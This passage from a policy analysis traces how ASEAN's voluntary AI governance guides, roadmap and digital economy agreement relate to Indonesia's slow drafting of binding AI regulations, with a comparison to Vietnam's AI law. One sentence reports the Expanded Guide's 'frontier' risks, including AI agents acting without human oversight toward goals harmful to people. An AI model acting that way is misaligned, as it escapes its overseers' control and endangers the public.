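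Kominfo pursued both voluntary and binding AI rules in the same week. On 29 January 2024, the day before senior officials met in Singapore, Usman Kansong, one of its directors general, said the ministry wanted comprehensive AI legislation in place before 2026, according to Expat Life Indonesia (2024). On 1 February, the first day of the ministers' meeting, Singapore Law Watch listed a report that Indonesia planned a binding ministerial regulation that year as a step towards a full law.

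In Kompas' *The Government will issue a Presidential Regulation and Ministerial Regulation* (6 May 2024), Nezar claimed that Indonesia was at the forefront in ASEAN because it would issue regulations and not just guidelines. He expected a ministerial or presidential regulation before the new government took office in October, and a law after that. The regulation would have more detailed definitions and legal provisions than the circular. Wahyudi Djafar, head of the Indonesian rights organisation ELSAM, wanted it to include risk categories and specify which institutions would be responsible.

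The ministry's reasons for voluntary regional rules also applied in Indonesia. In May, Nezar expected a binding regulation within about five months. In June, Kominfo's representative said that governments were still learning about AI and had too few experts. These statements were compatible if the planned regulation was short and left the details to sectoral authorities, but a ministry with few AI specialists would still have had to write it and supervise companies.

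The regulation was not ready on time. By September, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Bakal Hadirkan Peraturan Menteri Penggunaan AI di Indonesia*, Nezar was still undecided between a ministerial and a presidential regulation, and hoped that the next government would pass an AI law. When Setiadi left the ministry in October, the circular was still its guidance on AI. His successor, Meutya Hafid, promised in January 2025 to finish drafting a regulation within three months, as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia vows to complete AI regulation in three months* (2025) reported.

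## Did the voluntary guide lead to binding rules in ASEAN or Indonesia?

By early December 2026 the Guide had not led to binding AI rules in ASEAN, and Indonesia was still drafting the ones Setiadi had announced in 2023. ASEAN's members had signed a binding agreement on the digital economy that covers AI, but they began negotiating it before the digital ministers endorsed the Guide. Vietnam had passed its own AI law.

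### The working group and the Expanded Guide

Officials set up the working group WG-AI in Phnom Penh in March 2024. In January 2025, the digital ministers met in Bangkok and asked it to lead and coordinate all of ASEAN's AI initiatives, according to IMDA, which chairs the group. WG-AI develops assessments for particular industries, carries out joint research, trains officials, and writes regional frameworks and standards, though the standards do not bind member states.

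The group works closely with technology companies. Its June 2025 meeting in Singapore was held alongside a Microsoft seminar on AI, and its September meeting alongside a course for policymakers run with Google. Such events can teach officials who have little AI expertise, but they also give the companies a good opportunity to argue against strict rules. IMDA names UNESCO and the ASEAN Foundation among the group's other partners.

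WG-AI's main product so far is the Expanded Guide of 17 January 2025, which covers most of what the Guide left out about generative AI. It has nine policy areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where content came from), research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good.

The first guide is mostly for companies, which can follow it step by step. ASEAN wrote the second for regional policymakers and left out recommendations to national governments. Its proposals appear under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore", and it contains much less for a company to follow.

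Under the 2024 Guide, a bank that builds a customer chatbot on a foreign company's model, for example, should use its contract to get the information it needs from the developer. The Expanded Guide suggests that ASEAN members agree on what developers should generally disclose, much like the ingredients on a food label. It also suggests a common understanding of how responsibility is divided among the developer, the cloud provider, the bank and the user, as cloud computing companies already divide it with their customers. If ASEAN agreed on such a scheme, the result could be a "voluntary framework or set of principles".

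The Expanded Guide covers the six risks of generative AI from the first guide and adds "frontier" and "systemic" risks. The frontier risks include models that help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and AI agents that act without human oversight in pursuit of goals harmful to people. The systemic risks include effects on jobs and growing energy use. ASEAN presented these risks as matters for future consideration and recommended further study.

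The later guide's four detailed case studies cover a Vietnamese language model, a Thai language model, a testing project in Singapore and the consultancy Accenture's work across the region. None is specifically Indonesian, although the first guide included the Indonesian company Gojek.

### A roadmap with different steps for different countries

The Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 is closer to a work plan for governments. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted* dates its adoption to 5 March 2025. The roadmap describes ASEAN's guidance on generative AI as "upcoming", so the drafters had probably finished most of the roadmap before the Bangkok meeting in January.

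The Guide makes the same five recommendations to every government. In the Roadmap, ASEAN (2025) instead sorts countries by how ready they are for AI and recommends different actions for each group:

| Readiness | Examples of recommended actions |
| --- | --- |
| Emerging | Write a national AI strategy, choose a body to coordinate it and enforce data protection better |
| Promising | Strengthen the national AI body, promote tools for reducing risk and set up a sandbox |
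| Advanced | Update AI governance frameworks and develop targeted rules for people at risk |

The Roadmap therefore allows national regulation but does not require it. Experts consulted for the Roadmap thought that top-down approaches seldom worked in ASEAN because its members' finances, institutions and politics differ so much. The Roadmap also reports that unclear mandates and poor coordination held back existing AI programmes, and that governments gave responsible AI a lower priority than projects that attract venture capital. A binding regional rule would not by itself solve those problems.

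The Roadmap includes milestones that governments can track and a method for assessing readiness. This partly fulfils Fong's proposal that ASEAN monitor its members' progress, but members can ignore the milestones without penalty. Funding is another difficulty, because the US Agency for International Development paid for the Roadmap and the US government dismantled that agency in 2025.

### Hanoi and the AI Safety Network

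The digital ministers met again in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), they agreed to cooperate more on AI by "advancing policy harmonisation", with WG-AI leading. They also agreed to share good practice on AI infrastructure, set up sandboxes and strengthen ASEAN's collective voice in global AI governance.

Governments can harmonise their policies voluntarily, without adopting shared laws. The declaration sets no deadline and does not list the policies to align. In their communiqué, the ministers noted a project in which companies had helped to develop AI recommendations. ASEAN described these as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each member could choose what suited it. Two years after the Singapore meeting, ASEAN was still taking essentially the same approach as in the Guide.

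The newest institution is the ASEAN AI Safety Network. At their October 2025 summit, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish it, and its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers’ Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*, published before the network began operating, reported that it would promote safety research, help members adopt safety measures and support WG-AI. Both guides are among the documents that will guide its work. The network could give the region technical expertise that a written guide cannot, but its announced tasks do not include inspecting companies or ordering changes. In Hanoi, the ministers were still discussing how to put it into operation.

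The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), on safe and trustworthy AI, recognises both guides. Diplomatic recognition makes them better known but gives them no legal force.

In a September 2025 brief, the National Bureau of Asian Research (2025), an American research institute, accepted that voluntary rules let countries adapt AI governance to their own circumstances. But it argued that ASEAN must begin to consider more binding rules if it is serious about keeping new technologies safe. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* is milder, saying that voluntary rules have let members take their own approaches, "albeit at a cost".

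### A binding digital agreement with unknown AI duties

Trade ministers from all eleven ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. Officials had settled the last open issues there in late May. The signatories included Timor-Leste, which had joined ASEAN in October 2025.

*ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes DEFA as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on areas including data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Singapore's trade ministry expects it to enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. Members that are ready can start a project first, and others can join later.

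It is not yet clear whether DEFA contains any real duties on AI. The day after the signing, the text and the ratification procedure were still unpublished, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. In its official summary from May, ASEAN (2026) mentioned AI once, as an example of the emerging technologies the agreement covers, and did not describe any obligation.

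A binding agreement can contain clauses that require very little. VCCI's *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism* compares DEFA with the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a similar pact that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. The 2020 pact only requires governments to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for the ethical use of AI. DEFA's AI provisions may well be similar, and a government could then comply by continuing to promote the Guide. Even a strict duty would apply to governments first, and they would normally have to change national law before it bound companies.

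The Guide did not produce DEFA, since negotiations on the agreement began in September 2023, about five months before the Singapore meeting. The Guide could still have influenced the agreement's wording on AI, which readers can check once ASEAN publishes the text.

### Indonesia under Meutya Hafid

Under Setiadi's successor, Meutya Hafid, Indonesia supported the Bangkok Digital Declaration, a general statement that ASEAN's digital ministers adopted in January 2025. Every other member also supported it, so Indonesia's support is weak evidence of its own preferences.

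In June 2026, Indonesia urged ASEAN's members to develop a framework for governing AI collectively, amid concern that unequal access to AI could widen existing gaps in Southeast Asia (Astro Awani, *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama*, 2026). The appeal suggests that Indonesia did not consider the two guides sufficient. But ASEAN uses "framework" for voluntary documents too, so Indonesia was not necessarily calling for binding regional rules.

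Meutya favoured firmer rules at home, arguing for a specific AI law and for labels on AI-generated content. That same month she described a meeting with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who warns about its dangers, and stressed that regulation was important for reducing risk, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026). ASEAN has also addressed labelling. The 2024 Guide proposed work on watermarks, and content provenance is one of the Expanded Guide's nine areas. A national law could make labelling mandatory.

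### Two draft presidential regulations

Komdigi chose to start with presidential regulations, which the president can issue without the consent of the House of Representatives. This avoids the parliamentary delay that Setiadi had foreseen, but penalties are weaker because presidential regulations rank below laws and cannot create criminal offences.

Ary Fitria Nandini, who drafts legislation in the ministry's legal bureau, wrote in answers to a university student (*Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*) that the ministry was preparing two regulations. One would set out a national AI roadmap for 2026–2029, updating a 2020 strategy that predates the boom in generative AI. The other would cover AI ethics, including safety and security, because Indonesia lacked a systematic national guideline.

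A roadmap mainly sets out what government bodies should do and when. The ethics regulation is more likely to affect companies, but a binding regulation can still consist largely of general principles. The effect of this one will depend on whether it contains specific duties and a way to enforce them.

Like Setiadi, Nandini considered the circular a temporary measure and no substitute for binding law. She wrote that the ministry had issued it to fill a legal gap because legislation would take longer. The student also asked whether the ministry would amend the electronic transactions law or promote a new AI law. Nandini answered that there was no plan yet to amend that law for AI, and referred again to the two draft regulations. She did not mention an AI bill.

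The drafts have taken much longer than the ministry promised. Nezar had expected a binding regulation by October 2024, and Meutya's three-month deadline passed in April 2025. Nandini in one passage dates the roadmap 2025–2029 instead of 2026–2029, which may be left over from an earlier timetable. In June 2026, Harian Jogja's *Regulasi AI Disiapkan, Pemerintah Dorong Produktivitas Digital RI* (2026) reported that the government was preparing a presidential regulation to raise productivity and improve AI governance. In mid-July the government was still working on both the roadmap and the ethics rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026).

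In November, Nezar, still deputy minister, discussed the danger of attacks by AI agents and cooperation with the national cyber agency. CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing regulation. He may have meant one of the two existing drafts or something additional. On 3 December, Prayoga's *Komdigi Buka Peluang Investasi AI, GoTo dan Telkomsel Sudah Kembangkan Teknologi Ini* (2026) reported that the ministry was seeking foreign investment in Indonesian AI. There is no sign that the president had signed either regulation by then.

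An AI bill seems to be further away. CNN Indonesia's *DPR Sorot Penguasaan Data Platform Digital dan Perlindungan Konsumen* (2026) mentions a parliamentary working committee on AI, but such a committee can study a subject without proposing a law. The government is not known to have sent the House an AI bill.

Indonesia can make binding digital rules faster on narrower subjects. In March 2025 it issued PP Tunas, a government regulation on protecting children online that binds digital platforms. Meutya has since connected child protection with AI, and CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bicara Perlindungan Anak di Tengah Laju Perkembangan AI* (2026) reported in October that Indonesia had joined an international coalition on children's safety. Rules on other subjects could therefore impose some duties on AI companies before Indonesia has a general AI regulation.

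### Evidence that the Guide shaped the Indonesian drafts

There is little evidence that the Guide led to binding rules. Nandini never mentions ASEAN or the Guide. She attributes the roadmap to the president's programme, the 2020 strategy and the rapid progress of AI, and the ethics regulation to the lack of a national guideline. The timing also suggests domestic origins, because Setiadi had announced binding rules six weeks before ASEAN's ministers endorsed the Guide.

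Nandini's failure to mention the Guide is only weak evidence against its influence, because she was answering a student's questions, not listing the ministry's sources. The drafts could still cite the Guide, though a citation might only be a courtesy to a regional document that Indonesia had endorsed. Shared principles would be even weaker evidence of influence, as with the circular.

Unusual details in common would be more convincing evidence. If the ethics regulation used both the Guide's grid of probability and severity and its three levels of human involvement, the drafters almost certainly borrowed them. But they could have taken both from Singapore's 2020 framework, where ASEAN got them. Tracing them to the Guide itself would require a citation, testimony from a drafter, or a passage in the regulation that matches one ASEAN added to Singapore's text.

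Influence could also have come through WG-AI meetings, which bring officials from the member states together several times a year. Indonesian officials may have brought home ideas that later entered the drafts. This is plausible, but nobody has documented a case.

### Vietnam's binding law

Vietnam endorsed the same Guide in 2024. Its National Assembly adopted a binding Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers must classify their systems before putting them into use, and those with high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. The law also prohibits some uses of AI and requires labels on certain AI-generated content.

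The Guide has three risk levels as well, but this similarity, too, has several possible explanations, since the EU's AI Act also ranks systems by risk. The Guide has no equivalent of the prohibitions.

Vietnam did not treat its law as a break with ASEAN's approach. Nguyen Manh Hung, whose ministry had prepared the law, chaired the Hanoi meeting in January 2026. There, Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh called for "effective implementation" of the Guide, according to CAND's *Vietnam pledges continued active, responsible role in ASEAN digital cooperation*.

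The Guide left Vietnam and Indonesia free to decide whether to legislate. Domestic politics probably does more to explain why Vietnam has passed an AI law and Indonesia has not. Vietnam's single ruling party controls the National Assembly, while an Indonesian government has to win over a parliament of several parties. That would help explain why Indonesia has no AI law, but not why its presidential regulations, which need no vote in parliament, are also late.
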